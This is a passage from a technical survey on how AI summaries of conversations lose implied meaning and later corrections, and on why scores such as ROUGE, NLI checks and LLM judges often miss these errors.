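A summary can attribute every remark to the right speaker and still report a plan that the group later dropped. Sometimes the transcript includes the turn that would have prevented the mistake, such as Ben's remark that his sister is getting a taxi, but the summariser loses it or fails to connect it with earlier turns. In other cases the missing fact, such as the plan to surprise Ben's sister at the airport, was never in the transcript, so even careful reading would not recover it.

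### Corrections and reversals

In a constructed exchange from Seals and Shalin, a user asks a chatbot for a ticket to "Newark, sorry New York", and the chatbot offers a list of places called Newark. Seals and Shalin suggest summarising this as the user wanting to book a ticket to New York. The summary leaves out the slip and the correction, since neither matters to the reader.

In another of their examples, a user wants a reminder on "Friday August 4th", but Friday is the 5th. Seals and Shalin say the assistant should ask which day the user meant, and the summary should give the corrected date. If nobody asks, the transcript doesn't show which day was meant, and choosing one for the summary is a guess.

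People often correct themselves when they speak. In the problem-solving dialogues used for *Detecting and Correcting Speech Repairs*, 25% of turns contain at least one such correction. The paper's method finds and deletes the words the speaker abandoned, along with fillers such as "um" and "I mean". This is practical when the correction comes within a few words of the mistake, but much harder when the two are most of a meeting apart, as in this constructed example.

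In the fifth minute, Priya proposes opening a new ticket shop on 3 March. Leila agrees, provided the bank has finished its security checks by then, and Tom says he'll put the date on the website straight away. The group spends the next forty minutes on prices and staffing. Then Leila reads out a message from the bank saying it needs until the tenth. "Forget the third, then," says Priya. "We'll go a fortnight later."

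The shop will now open on 17 March. Priya's last remark doesn't mention the shop or the month, and it gives the new date only in relation to the old one, so the summariser also needs her first remark, which on its own gives the wrong date. The reason for the change also depends on Leila's condition from the start of the meeting. Unlike "Newark", the old date probably belongs in the summary, because Tom may already have published it.

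Real group chats contain similar changes. In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 50 Chinese group chats that included an AI assistant. In one chat, the members agree to leave for a trip on 1 May. The next day somebody suggests leaving on 30 April to avoid the holiday rush, and the group accepts. Hundreds of messages later, a member asks the assistant to post a reminder about tickets and costs. Nothing in the request indicates that the date has changed, and an answer that gives 1 May loses points.

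When a model received the whole preceding chat, it scored 0.505 out of 1 on requests that depended on a single earlier fact and 0.303 on requests that involved a revised fact. The requests with revisions also required the model to combine several facts, so the revision may not explain the whole drop. Most of the requests ask for something other than a summary, and Hu and colleagues don't report the summary scores separately.

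A change can also remain unsettled. In an example from *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026), a workplace team plans to rely on exported training records for audits. Around 1,800 messages later, somebody questions whether these exports meet the rule that records must be unalterable. Nearly a thousand messages after that, somebody proposes adding a log that nobody can edit. All three messages are relevant, but a summary that gave them equal weight would misreport the team's current position, as would one that presented the log as agreed when it had only been proposed.

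DialogSum, one of the two main datasets, seems to contain few reversals of this kind. Zou, Horvitz and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Remask, Repair*, had a small Llama model summarise only the first half of each dialogue, then automatically scored how well the full dialogue supported each summary. These summaries averaged 0.85, compared with 0.83 for summaries of the full dialogues. The score doesn't penalise a summary for omitting the second half, but it should fall if later turns often contradicted earlier ones.

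Zou and colleagues designed artificial news timelines in which later reports overturn earlier ones. Summaries of the first half scored 0.54, while summaries of the full timelines scored 0.86. The gap doesn't show how often conversations change direction, because these are news reports chosen for their corrections. But it does suggest that a system could do well on DialogSum without handling reversals well.

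### How a summariser loses the decisive turn

The ticket-shop meeting can go wrong in at least three ways, depending on how the system handles a long transcript.

If the model reads the whole transcript at once, it has both of Priya's remarks, but it may give too much weight to one part of the meeting or fail to connect "the third" with a date mentioned forty minutes earlier.

If the system splits the transcript into chunks, the model summarises the last one without the earlier turns about what was planned for 3 March. It might write that Priya postponed something by a fortnight. A second step then has to merge this with an earlier summary that gives 3 March as the opening date, and it may fail to link the two sentences as descriptions of the same event.

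Other systems keep a running summary and update it as new turns arrive. After ten minutes, the summary might say that the team agreed on an opening date, without giving the date. That is accurate and may seem detailed enough at the time, but when someone later says "a fortnight later", the system has no date to count from.

### Which parts of a conversation summaries favour

Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025), in *PoSum-Bench*, tested whether summaries favour the beginning or the end of a conversation. They gathered 2,773 conversations, including English meetings, everyday dialogues and sales calls, and 500 French calls to the Paris transport authority. Ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters wrote summaries, and so did GPT-4o. The test has three steps:

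1. A program compares the meaning of every sentence in the conversation with every sentence in the summary, and records the best match.
2. It marks conversation sentences with unusually weak matches as skipped.
3. It checks where the skipped sentences are. If the summary mostly skips late material, the program classes it as favouring the beginning, and vice versa.

These are the results for short conversations, which average 667 tokens:

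| Models and language | Favours the beginning | Favours the end | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models, English | 37–47% | 23–32% | 26–35% |
| GPT-4o, English | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Ten open models, French | 43–52% | 46–55% | 1–3% |
| GPT-4o, French | 47% | 51% | 3% |

In English, all eleven models favoured the beginning more often than the end. A model can easily take in 667 tokens, so context limits can't explain this. The pattern would be harmful in a chat where people make a plan early and change it later, although Sun and colleagues didn't check whether the summaries missed such changes. The French results may reflect the kind of conversation more than the language, since a call centre usually resolves the caller's problem near the end of the call.

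The measured strength of the preference falls from about 1.5 in short English conversations to 0.03 in the longest group, which averages 20,549 tokens. Sun and colleagues warn against taking this as an improvement, because the models may simply cover less of a long conversation. Their formula suggests another reason for caution. The score for favouring the beginning is

(1/*k*) × Σ *wᵢrᵢ*,

where *k* is the number of skipped sentences, *rᵢ* depends on the position of each one, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. The sum is therefore already an average, and dividing it by *k* makes the score smaller whenever a summary skips more sentences. The score for favouring the end has the same form. Summaries of long meetings skip far more sentences, so the measured preference would shrink even if the summariser were just as one-sided as before.

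A control test by Sun and colleagues fits this explanation. They made artificial summaries by copying the first 35% of each conversation. These summaries are equally one-sided for short chats and long meetings, but their score fell from 1.55 for the chats to 0.09 for the meetings.

The direction of the preference is more informative for long meetings. The program still classed 81% of the copied openings as favouring the beginning, while the models' summaries divided about equally between beginning and end. This doesn't show that the models covered the whole meeting evenly, because the test compares only the two ends. A model that ignored the middle could probably get the same result, and artificial summaries copied entirely from the middle also divided about equally.

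### Summaries of a conversation that is still going on

People in a busy group chat often want to catch up on the last few minutes of messages, which depend on others sent days or weeks earlier. *Don't Scroll Back* tests this situation with 900 excerpts from 35 dialogues of up to 160,000 tokens. Each excerpt is 1,024 tokens long, or about five minutes of conversation. Three language models identified the important messages that a reader couldn't understand without the earlier history, and the messages that would explain them. At least two models had to agree on each annotation.

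The missing information is of three types, and each has an example from a workplace chat:

- A referent. Somebody asks colleagues to have "the other party" send test requests, and only the history shows that this means the company's external sales partners.
- A detail. Somebody plans to reuse an earlier "distributed lock solution", and the history explains how it worked.
- A reason or connection. Somebody announces a final decision on how to select emission factors without saying what it is. An earlier message gives the rule, which is to use the customer's own figures first and the built-in database only if there are none.

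The summariser received the excerpt plus a "memory" of up to 1,024 tokens from the history. The experiment compared several ways of filling this memory with supplying the full history or exactly the evidence needed. The first column of figures shows how much of the missing information was in the memory, and the others show how much appeared in the summary.

| What the summariser received | In the memory | Referents in the summary | Details in the summary | Reasons and connections in the summary |
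|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the evidence needed | 100% | 80% | 74% | 73% |
| The full history | 84% | 36% | 37% | 21% |
| Results of a search for what is missing | 70% | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Results of the best ordinary search | 54% | 46% | 34% | 26% |
| The most recent messages | 41% | 37% | 27% | 23% |
| A running summary | 36% | 27% | 21% | 13% |
| Merged summaries of separate segments | 32% | 21% | 19% | 7% |

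Both summary-based memories drew on the full history, yet they kept less of the necessary information than a memory containing only the most recent messages. A model writing a running summary can't predict which details people will refer to later. Ordinary search did better because it kept the original messages, but it looked for text resembling the excerpt, and a relevant message may not resemble it. For example, "Forget the third" has few words in common with a proposal to open a ticket shop in March. The paper's method first identifies what information the excerpt is missing and then searches for it.

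The summarisers didn't always use the evidence they had. With the full history, they had 84% of the missing information but used much less than half of it. Even with exactly the right evidence, they left out at least a fifth. For dialogues longer than 64,000 tokens, adding the full history also reduced their coverage of the important content in the excerpt itself from 65% to 13%. All three summarisers were small models, so stronger ones may well cope better with a full history.

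Summaries written without any history scored highest on faithfulness, between 0.91 and 0.92. Repeating "the other party" is faithful, just as reporting that Ben's sister lands at six is.

Language models did both the annotation and the scoring, so the benchmark leaves out any gaps the models didn't notice. Two thirds of the excerpts come from EverMemBench, a collection of workplace dialogues that Hu and colleagues list as synthetic. People in real workplaces may leave more unsaid, or refer to things nobody wrote down.

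### Background that was never in the transcript

Suppose Tom points at a chart during the ticket-shop meeting and says, "This one's too high." The transcript doesn't show whether he means a price, a forecast or a staffing cost, and the earlier turns won't help if nobody named it. The system would need the chart, and perhaps a record of where Tom was pointing.

Seals and Shalin borrow a distinction from Jon Barwise and John Perry between observable features of a conversation, such as who is speaking and where, and the speakers' common ground. A device can often supply a speaker's location, and a company can supply the documents for a meeting, but there may be no record of the speakers' shared memories.

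When a conversation relies on professional knowledge, it is hard to judge how much the reader needs explained. Seals and Shalin say that a summary of an anatomy lecture should define new terms, but a summary of a meeting between doctors about their patients shouldn't.

*What Are They Talking About?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can explain a discussion to an outsider when they are given the background. Pairs of experts read a news article and then discussed it, producing 100 discussions. Twelve models received the article and the discussion, and had to summarise the relevant background and, separately, each person's opinions. The opinion summary had to replace vague references with what they meant. In one discussion, "him" and "this team" mean the rugby player Louis Rees-Zammit and the Kansas City Chiefs.

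In one version of the task, the models selected background paragraphs from the article, and in the other they wrote the background themselves. GPT-4o had the best average over the two versions, at just under 69%. When the models wrote the background, they included on average only 46% of the facts the experts considered essential, and many of the facts they included were irrelevant to the discussion. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

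The errors in the opinion summaries are more revealing. Credit to the wrong person was rare. In most failures, the model either left a reference vague or explained it wrongly. Converting the percentages to counts for the version with selected paragraphs gives the following results:

| Model | Opinions with a reference left vague | Opinions with a reference explained wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 117 |
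| GPT-4o-mini | 517 | 107 |

The larger model left far fewer references unexplained, but it made slightly more wrong guesses. A reader can see that "this team" is vague and look it up, but can't tell from the summary that it names the wrong team. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues also asked the models to review and revise their answers, which changed the scores very little. GPT-4o became somewhat more likely to leave a reference vague and less likely to explain it wrongly.

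The study shows that models could recover a fair amount of common ground when given the document it came from. This case is unusually favourable because a single article contained the shared background. Readers can also check the added names and facts against that article, which avoids most of the dispute over adding inferred content. GPT-4o classified the errors, including its own, so the exact counts should be read with some caution.

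### When half of the conversation is missing

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Ebert, Singh and colleagues removed all of one speaker's words from written and spoken conversations, then had Claude Sonnet 4 either reconstruct the missing turns or summarise the conversation without them. Smart glasses might produce such a one-sided transcript if they record only the wearer, for privacy or legal reasons.

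Sometimes the remaining turns make the missing one fairly clear. In one example, a speaker invites someone to the office tomorrow morning and, after a hidden reply, says, "Then I'll see you in the afternoon." The other person evidently couldn't come in the morning or preferred the afternoon. In another example, somebody is "in a flap" about an interview. The friend's real reply was reassuring, but the model guessed that the friend asked what the interview was for and when it was. A summary based on that guess would say the friend asked for information and leave out the reassurance.

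People are poor at spotting such inventions when they see only the neighbouring turns. For Candor, a collection of unscripted video calls, a majority of judges preferred the reconstructed turn in 40% of cases and the real one in 11%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the reconstructions with the real turns, it rated their similarity of meaning at only about 1.6 out of 5 on average.

The same problem affected the summaries. With the complete conversations as a reference, GPT-4o generally preferred summaries of the one-sided transcripts to summaries based on reconstructed turns. The summaries made without reconstruction also contained a smaller share of unsupported details. Both results held in all four datasets, with Candor cut into excerpts of about 25 turns. However, reconstruction recovered more of the important details in one collection of written conversations about travel and restaurant bookings,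 where the missing replies are probably easier to predict.

Full-length Candor calls were an exception, with summaries based on reconstructed turns doing better. Ebert and colleagues suspect length was the reason, because the result reversed when they cut the same calls into excerpts. Five people who rated some of the summaries tended to find those based on reconstructions smoother and more balanced between the two speakers, but less accurate.

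The researchers also tried telling the model to write "xxxx" wherever it lacked a specific detail. Its score for avoiding invented details rose from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5 on the written booking conversations, but only from 2.0 to 2.2 on Candor, which contains unscripted speech. A summary can leave a similar gap in ordinary words, as in "Tom said that one of the figures on the chart was too high." The reader can see what is missing and can still ask Tom which figure he meant.

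## How these errors are scored, and why common scores miss them

Checking a summary by hand means reading the whole transcript, so researchers mostly rely on automatic scores. Some compare the summary with a human-written one, and others compare it with the transcript or a list of facts it should contain. Researchers developed many of these scores on news articles, where less of the meaning is implied than in conversation.

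### Counting shared words

ROUGE measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference, usually a summary by a person. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as widely used. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Precision is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. F1 combines the two:

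F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference).

Suppose the reference for Ana and Ben's exchange is "Ben cannot come on Friday".

| Summary | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben can come on Friday" (false) | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| "Ben declines the invitation" (correct) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 0.22 |
| "Ben says his sister's flight lands at six" (literal) | 1 | 1/8 | 1/5 | 0.15 |

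The false summary scores much higher because only one of its words is wrong. Even "Ben can't come on Friday" scores no better than the false summary, with 0.80 if the program treats "can't" as one word and 0.73 if it splits it at the apostrophe. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, gives the false summary 0.50 and "Ben declines the invitation" zero.

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a similar example about the Apollo 11 mission, in which a false answer that repeats the reference's phrases outscores a correct answer that uses synonyms. Having several references, such as the three for each DialogSum test dialogue, makes it more likely that one of them uses the same words as a correct summary. But if the reference writer reported Ben's reply literally, the literal summary gets the top score.

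BERTScore compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves, which makes it more tolerant of paraphrase (*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, 2026). That should help it credit a paraphrase such as "declines", but it probably helps much less in separating "can" from "cannot", since the two occur in similar sentences.

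*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared several scores with human judgements of faithfulness on 2,246 news summaries. For individual summaries, the correlation with human judgements was 0.32 for ROUGE-1 and 0.01 for BERTScore. For rankings of the nine summarisation systems, ROUGE-1's correlation was 0.88. ROUGE may therefore rank systems reasonably well without showing whether a particular summary is faithful. These results come from news summaries by older systems, so they may not hold for systems that differ mainly in how they handle implied meaning.

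Researchers still report ROUGE for dialogue summaries, often alongside other measures. *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (2026) uses both ROUGE and BERTScore on summaries of interrogations, but adds an LLM judge because the two scores miss distinctions that matter in this setting. Among other things, the judge checks whether the summary captures deception, such as lies.

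### Checking whether the transcript supports a statement

Natural language inference (NLI) does not need a reference summary. An NLI model takes a premise, here the transcript, and a hypothesis, here a statement from the summary. It labels the statement entailed if it is definitely correct given the transcript, contradicted if it is definitely incorrect, and neutral otherwise.

Under this definition, a perfect NLI model would reject every implicature. It would accept the literal summary of Ben's first reply but reject "Ben isn't coming", which is not definitely correct given that reply because he can still add that his sister is getting a taxi.

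NLI models do accept some implied statements. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, found that an early model learned some but not all pragmatic inferences from ordinary NLI training. It reliably recognised what a sentence with "only" takes for granted, even when the sentence was negated.

Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, measured the gap with newer models. They built a dataset of 10,000 short situations, each with one statement that it implies, one that it explicitly supports, one neutral statement and one that contradicts it. In one, Diane asks Sophie whether she wants to go to a party, and Sophie says, "I am too tired." The explicit statement is that Sophie claims to be too tired, and the implied one is that she would prefer not to go.

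A model trained on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset, classified 96.5% of the explicit statements as entailed but only 52.8% of the implied ones. The training data probably explains much of this gap, since the researchers estimate that under 4% of the entailed statements in MNLI are implied. Training a model on their own data raised its accuracy on a three-label version of their test from 77.8% to 90.9% and hardly changed its performance on the older tests. An NLI model can therefore learn to accept implied statements if people decide it should. However, a language model wrote most of the text in the researchers' dataset, and the situations are too short for anyone to withdraw an implicature later.

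Scoring a long conversation in chunks can also miss a later change of plan. *SAUCE* compares each fact in a summary with the transcript five lines at a time, and counts the fact as supported if any chunk supports it. In the ticket-shop meeting, the lines in which Priya proposes 3 March and Tom offers to publish the date could easily be enough to support "The shop will open on 3 March". Priya later says "Forget the third, then", but that line is in a different chunk and cannot overturn the first result.

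The same paper tests its NLI model on statements about recorded telephone conversations. Given the whole conversation and the threshold that *SAUCE* uses, the model accepted 92.2% of the supported statements but rejected only 39.7% of the unsupported ones. Some statements labelled unsupported may have had support elsewhere in the conversation, since the annotators had worked from excerpts. Most of the mistakes involved a swapped speaker or tense. In one, speaker A says of someone else, "he plays on MURPHY BROWN", and the model accepted the statement that A plays on the show.

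A model that can take in only part of a long text may also miss the relevant turn. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) finds none of the single-pass methods it tests usable for summaries, partly because recognising a wrong detail can depend on text that was cut from the input. Checking sentence by sentence worked better but took about twenty times as much computation.

Rewording a summary can also change its score. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that at least one of six checkers consistently changed its scores when researchers used a negation to reword a summary without changing its meaning. Such a checker might score "Ben isn't coming" and "Ben is staying away" differently.

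### Asking questions about the summary

Other checks use question answering. A program picks key phrases from the summary, writes a question about each, and has a model answer the questions from the transcript. The summary passes if the answers match it.

For "Ben can't come on Friday", the questions might be "Who can't come on Friday?" and "When can't Ben come?" A model could well answer "Ben" and "Friday" from Ana and Ben's two lines, and the summary would pass. The false summary leads to "Who can come on Friday?" and "When can Ben come?", and a careless model could give the same two answers, so that summary would pass too. The error is in the word "can", but the expected answers are only a name and a day. A more careful model might mark all four questions as unanswerable from the transcript, and then even the correct summary would fail.

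### Scoring fact by fact

Many recent studies split the summary and the conversation into small pieces and count them, as Zhou, Li and colleagues did when they compared 28 models. Song and colleagues use three formulas:

- faithfulness = summary sentences without a factual error / all summary sentences
- completeness = key facts that the summary conveys / all key facts
- conciseness = summary sentences that convey a key fact / all summary sentences

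In one example, only one of a summary's three sentences is factually correct, so its faithfulness is 33%. The summary conveys three of the four key facts, so its completeness is 75%. Two of its three sentences relate to those facts, so its conciseness is about 67%. Ideally, people write the list of key facts, but a language model can do it if no human list exists.

A sentence can contain several claims, so *Don't Scroll Back* measures faithfulness by splitting each sentence into facts and dividing the number of supported facts by the total number in the summary. We can apply this score to three constructed summaries that all begin "Ana asks Ben whether he is coming on Friday." The literal one continues "Ben says his sister's flight lands at six", the interpreted one "Ben probably can't, because of his sister's flight", and the false one "Ben says he is." The interpreted summary contains three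 facts (Ana's question, Ben's probable absence and the reason for it), and the others contain two each. The list of key facts has two entries, Ana's question and either what Ben meant or what he said.

| Summary | Faithfulness, direct support only | Faithfulness, inference allowed | Completeness, if the list has "Ben is probably not coming" | Completeness, if the list has "The flight lands at six" |
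|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Interpreted | 33% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| False | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the judge requires direct support, the most useful summary gets the lowest faithfulness score, below the false one. If the list of key facts also leaves out implied meaning, the literal summary gets a perfect score on both measures. Fact-level scoring can therefore handle implied meaning only if someone has included it in the list and told the judge to accept it.

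Vague summaries such as "Ana and Ben discussed Friday" also score well on faithfulness, because they contain little that could be wrong. When *SAUCE* gave GPT-4o transcripts with speech-recognition and translation errors, the summaries became more general. Their faithfulness stayed above 90% on average, while their completeness fell by almost half.

### Detectors on summaries from 2023 models

Ferracane and colleagues tested several of these checks on the summaries in their annotation study. Each check classified summaries by whether they contained an inconsistency. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries a check catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing gives about 50%.

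| Detector | Summaries by fine-tuned summarisers | Summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval (questions) | 47.54% | 49.47% |
| QAFactEval (questions) | 45.00% | 39.84% |
| SummaC-ZS (NLI) | 43.29% | 49.70% |
| SummaC-Conv (NLI) | 51.18% | 46.92% |
| ChatGPT, asked directly whether the summary is consistent | 73.00% | 60.34% |
| ChatGPT, one general prompt for unsupported passages, with examples | 72.18% | 64.84% |
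| ChatGPT, a separate prompt for each type of error, with examples | 75.61% | 70.27% |

The question-based and NLI checks were useless here, although two of them, QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv, had correlations above 0.8 with human judgements in the news study by Song and colleagues. QAFactEval's 39.84% is oddly low, since reversing all its verdicts would have given about 60%. According to the paper, scores above a threshold were classed as unfaithful, but a high QAFactEval score normally means that a summary is faithful. This may only be a wording error, but it is a reason for some caution about the exact figures for these four checks.

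ChatGPT did better, especially when it searched for one type of error at a time. The prompt for circumstantial inference, for example, included an explanation that speakers often leave out what they both know. ChatGPT first listed suspicious passages. Given a second prompt, it then rated from 1 to 5 how well the dialogue supported each one, and anything below 5 counted as an error. Every version of ChatGPT still did worse on the summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca than on those by the older systems, which fits the larger share of plausible guesses in the newer summaries.

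Finding the faulty words was much harder than classifying the whole summary. On the GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries, the best detector had an F1 score of 33.22% against the passages annotators had marked, while QAFactEval had 8.54%. The best score was about half of what the two human annotators scored against each other. These results are for the ChatGPT of that time and are outdated, but the gain from telling the detector what kind of error to look for may still be relevant.

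### Newer LLM judges

Ramnath and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on their 192 annotated summaries of conversations with an AI assistant. Four LLM judges received a definition and examples of one error at a time and marked each summary sentence that contained it. For missed turns, they marked turns of the conversation instead. The judges did this five times, and the researchers combined the answers. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

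| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed turn | 82.9% | 60.3% | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
| Extrinsic context (an added explanation) | 72.9% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Wrong linking | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
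| Extrinsic conversation (an invented remark) | 62.8% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |

Changed meaning is the closest of these categories to a pragmatic failure. It covers exaggeration, misread idioms and questions reported as statements, but also plain factual slips such as tofu for mushrooms. All four judges did little better than guessing. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges accept changes that their moderately strict annotators did not. If so, part of the problem is disagreement about how much a summary may change, and a judge with better comprehension wouldn't necessarily agree with the annotators more often.

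The higher figures may also hide many false alarms. About 40 of the 192 summaries contained viewpoint distortion. If GPT-5 was equally accurate on summaries with and without this distortion, it caught about 31 of the 40 and wrongly flagged about 33 of the other 152, so about half of the summaries it flagged had no viewpoint distortion. Judges based on newer models may do better.

In another part of the experiment, the judges looked for hallucinations in general, using four different definitions of a hallucination. GPT-5's balanced accuracy ranged from 62.9% to 67.2% across the definitions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 64.8% to 68.4%. Claude did best with the researchers' own definition, as expected, since the human labels follow it, but GPT-5 did just as well with the definition from *FineSurE* as with the researchers' own.

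### Two meanings of "supported"

The four definitions in that experiment were all attempts to describe similar errors, but other definitions differ on whether a summary may state what was only implied. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) instruct their judges to accept a sentence only if each claim is "directly supported by, or trivially entailed by" the source, and to reject it when in doubt. "Ben can't come on Friday" would probably fail that test, but would probably pass under the more lenient faithfulness prompt in *Don't Scroll Back*, which accepts reasonable inference.

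The definition can also change within a paper. To score completeness, *Don't Scroll Back* has a judge find the most important claim in each important message and check that the summary states it, giving no credit if the claim is "only implied through commonsense". That is reasonable, because a summary that repeats Ben's remark about the flight shouldn't get credit for an answer that readers have to work out. But the rule helps only if the judge decides that Ben's main claim is that he isn't coming. If the judge picks the landing time instead, a summary that repeats the remark gets full credit and one that says he isn't coming gets none.

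A faithfulness score for conversations means little unless readers know the judge's instructions. Vachhani and colleagues showed this with two very different scores for the same medical notes.

### Human labels are not strict either

Researchers usually validate an automatic score by comparing it with human labels. Zhang and colleagues question whether these labels follow the usual definition, under which a summary is faithful only if every sentence is. If a faithful sentence scores 1 and an unfaithful one scores 0, the label for the whole summary should be the lowest sentence score. A summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one should therefore be labelled 0, but its average is 0.67, and annotators who give a single overall verdict may well call it faithful.

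To test this, Zhang and colleagues had five open language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries and other generated texts. They checked whether the existing labels correlated better with the minimum or the average of these judgements. With a perfect judge, a strict annotator's labels would match the minimum exactly. The researchers prove that the minimum should still correlate better if the judge makes few enough errors, and a manual check of 492 sentences suggested that all five judges met this condition.

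The average correlated better than the minimum for all five judges in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two. With the largest judge on HaluEval, the biggest collection, the correlation was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum. The researchers call this tendency averaging bias. They also reviewed some of the sentences that all five judges had flagged in supposedly faithful summaries, and confirmed 50% to 89% of them as errors, depending on the collection.

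The two collections with the clearest result are not the best evidence about human annotators. HaluEval assumed that existing news summaries were faithful and used ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions, so nobody judged the summaries one by one. The other collection is mostly answers to questions and similar texts, and more than half of the sentences in the manual check were fragments or otherwise unclear.

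A smaller experiment in the appendix is more relevant to conversations because it uses TofuEval, a set of summaries of interviews and council meetings in which experts labelled every sentence. Zhang and colleagues split 4,903 sentences into about 23,000 smaller claims and repeated the comparison within sentences. The average again correlated better with the experts' labels for all five judges, by 0.11 to 0.16. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that the experts accepted.

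One of these sentences states that a city will provide a 10.4-acre parcel for housing. The source reports only a recommendation to approve a term sheet, so the summary presents a proposal as a decision, and the expert label does not mark the error. A sentence from another dataset reports unanimous support for a resolution when the source says only that "the ayes have it".

However, Zhang and colleagues checked ten flagged TofuEval sentences by hand and confirmed only four as errors. Judges given such a strict prompt may reject both real mistakes and fair readings of what a speaker meant. When human annotators label a sentence "faithful", they may have accepted an inference deliberately or overlooked it. A scorer may therefore agree closely with these labels only because it is lenient in the same places.

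### What a test of pragmatic faithfulness would need

A better test could use pairs of dialogues in which one turn changes the implied meaning. For example, Ben's implied no becomes a yes if Ana starts their exchange with an extra message, "We're surprising your sister at the airport on Friday".

The summariser would get credit only if it handled both versions correctly. A summariser that repeated Ben's words would fail both, and one that always read a flight as an excuse would fail the second. Someone who hadn't seen the dialogue could read each summary and answer a question such as "Should Ana expect Ben on Friday?", with "probably" and "can't tell" among the choices. This tests whether the summary conveys what the reader needs to know, whatever its wording.

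The same pair of dialogues can test a scorer. We write one summary in which Ben is probably coming and one in which he probably isn't, and combine each with both dialogues. The scorer should accept only the two combinations in which the summary fits the dialogue. A scorer that accepts everything, rejects everything or ignores Ana's extra message gets exactly two of the four verdicts right, so its score can't be mistaken for evidence of understanding. The detector and judge experiments described above didn't use such pairs. Havaldar and colleagues use a fairly similar design, but they keep the situation fixed and vary the statement. Their separate labels for explicit and implied support would still be useful, because a scorer could then report how much of a summary rests on inference instead of counting it all as right or wrong.

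The pairs would also have to come from both real and invented conversations, and include implicatures that a speaker withdraws much later. Several people would need to read each dialogue independently, because they will often disagree. In the telephone data that *SAUCE* uses, all the annotators agreed on only half of the statements. Dialogues that divide careful readers could stay in the test with "unclear" as the expected answer. A summary in which Ben gives no definite reply would then be correct.

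## Tests of whether models understand implied meaning

Hardly any studies have tested summaries in this way. Most evidence about whether models understand implied meaning comes from comprehension tests, in which a model reads a short dialogue and picks an interpretation. These tests don't involve writing a summary, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model would write one.

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) includes a typical test item. Betsy has been to a talent show in which a friend, Alex, took part. When you ask her how Alex's performance was, she replies, "Alex sang a song." The model has to pick her meaning from four options. The right answer is that Alex performed dully, because Betsy said much less than the question called for. The literal option repeats her words, and the two distractors are about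 her fondness for talent shows and a supposed romantic interest in Alex. The model's score is the percentage of items on which it picks the implied meaning.

### What the question gives away

A summariser gets much less help with the same exchange in a long chat. In the test, the model is asked what Betsy "meant" by one particular sentence and given a list of answers that includes the right one. A summariser has to detect that "Alex sang a song" is an odd reply, work out the meaning without any options, and decide whether to include it in the summary.

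Suppose, for illustration, that a summariser detects 70% of the implied meanings in a conversation, interprets 95% of those correctly, and includes 90% of the correct ones in the summary. About 60% of the implied meanings (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90) then reach the reader. The same model could score near 95% on a multiple-choice test, because the test measures only interpretation.

Some prompts reveal even more. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, tells the models that one interpretation is implied and the other literal, and explains the difference. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) studies how models respond to users, but its prompts supply the type of implicature. The paper warns against treating its results as evidence that models make such inferences unaided.

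Many tests also can't detect when a model reads an implied meaning into a literal remark. If every item has an implied meaning, a model that always assumes one can score very well. Kang's test guards against this by including speakers who mean what they say, and both people and models did better on these items.

An earlier benchmark, *DiPlomat*, tests more directly whether models notice implied meaning. Li, Zhu and Zheng collected 4,177 short dialogues from American public-radio interviews. The model must find the turns whose intended meaning differs from the literal one, then choose the best of five explanations. The best model scored below 70% on this task. In one dialogue, a former senator jokes that the interviewer would have grown tired of having him on television. The interviewer answers, "Well, I doubt that, Senator", politely implying that he was always welcome.

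Even this task is easier than finding an implied meaning in a meeting. The dialogues average 4.1 turns, of which 1.56 have an implied meaning, so a model that picked a turn at random would be right more than a third of the time. The task also reveals that there is an implied meaning to find.

Putting an implied meaning into words can be much harder than picking it from a list. Yue, Song and colleagues tested models on both tasks in *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, using dialogues from a Chinese sitcom. GPT-4 scored 94.0% on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, about the same as the 93.1% people scored on a sample of 32 questions. CausalLM, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 78.5%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.0%.

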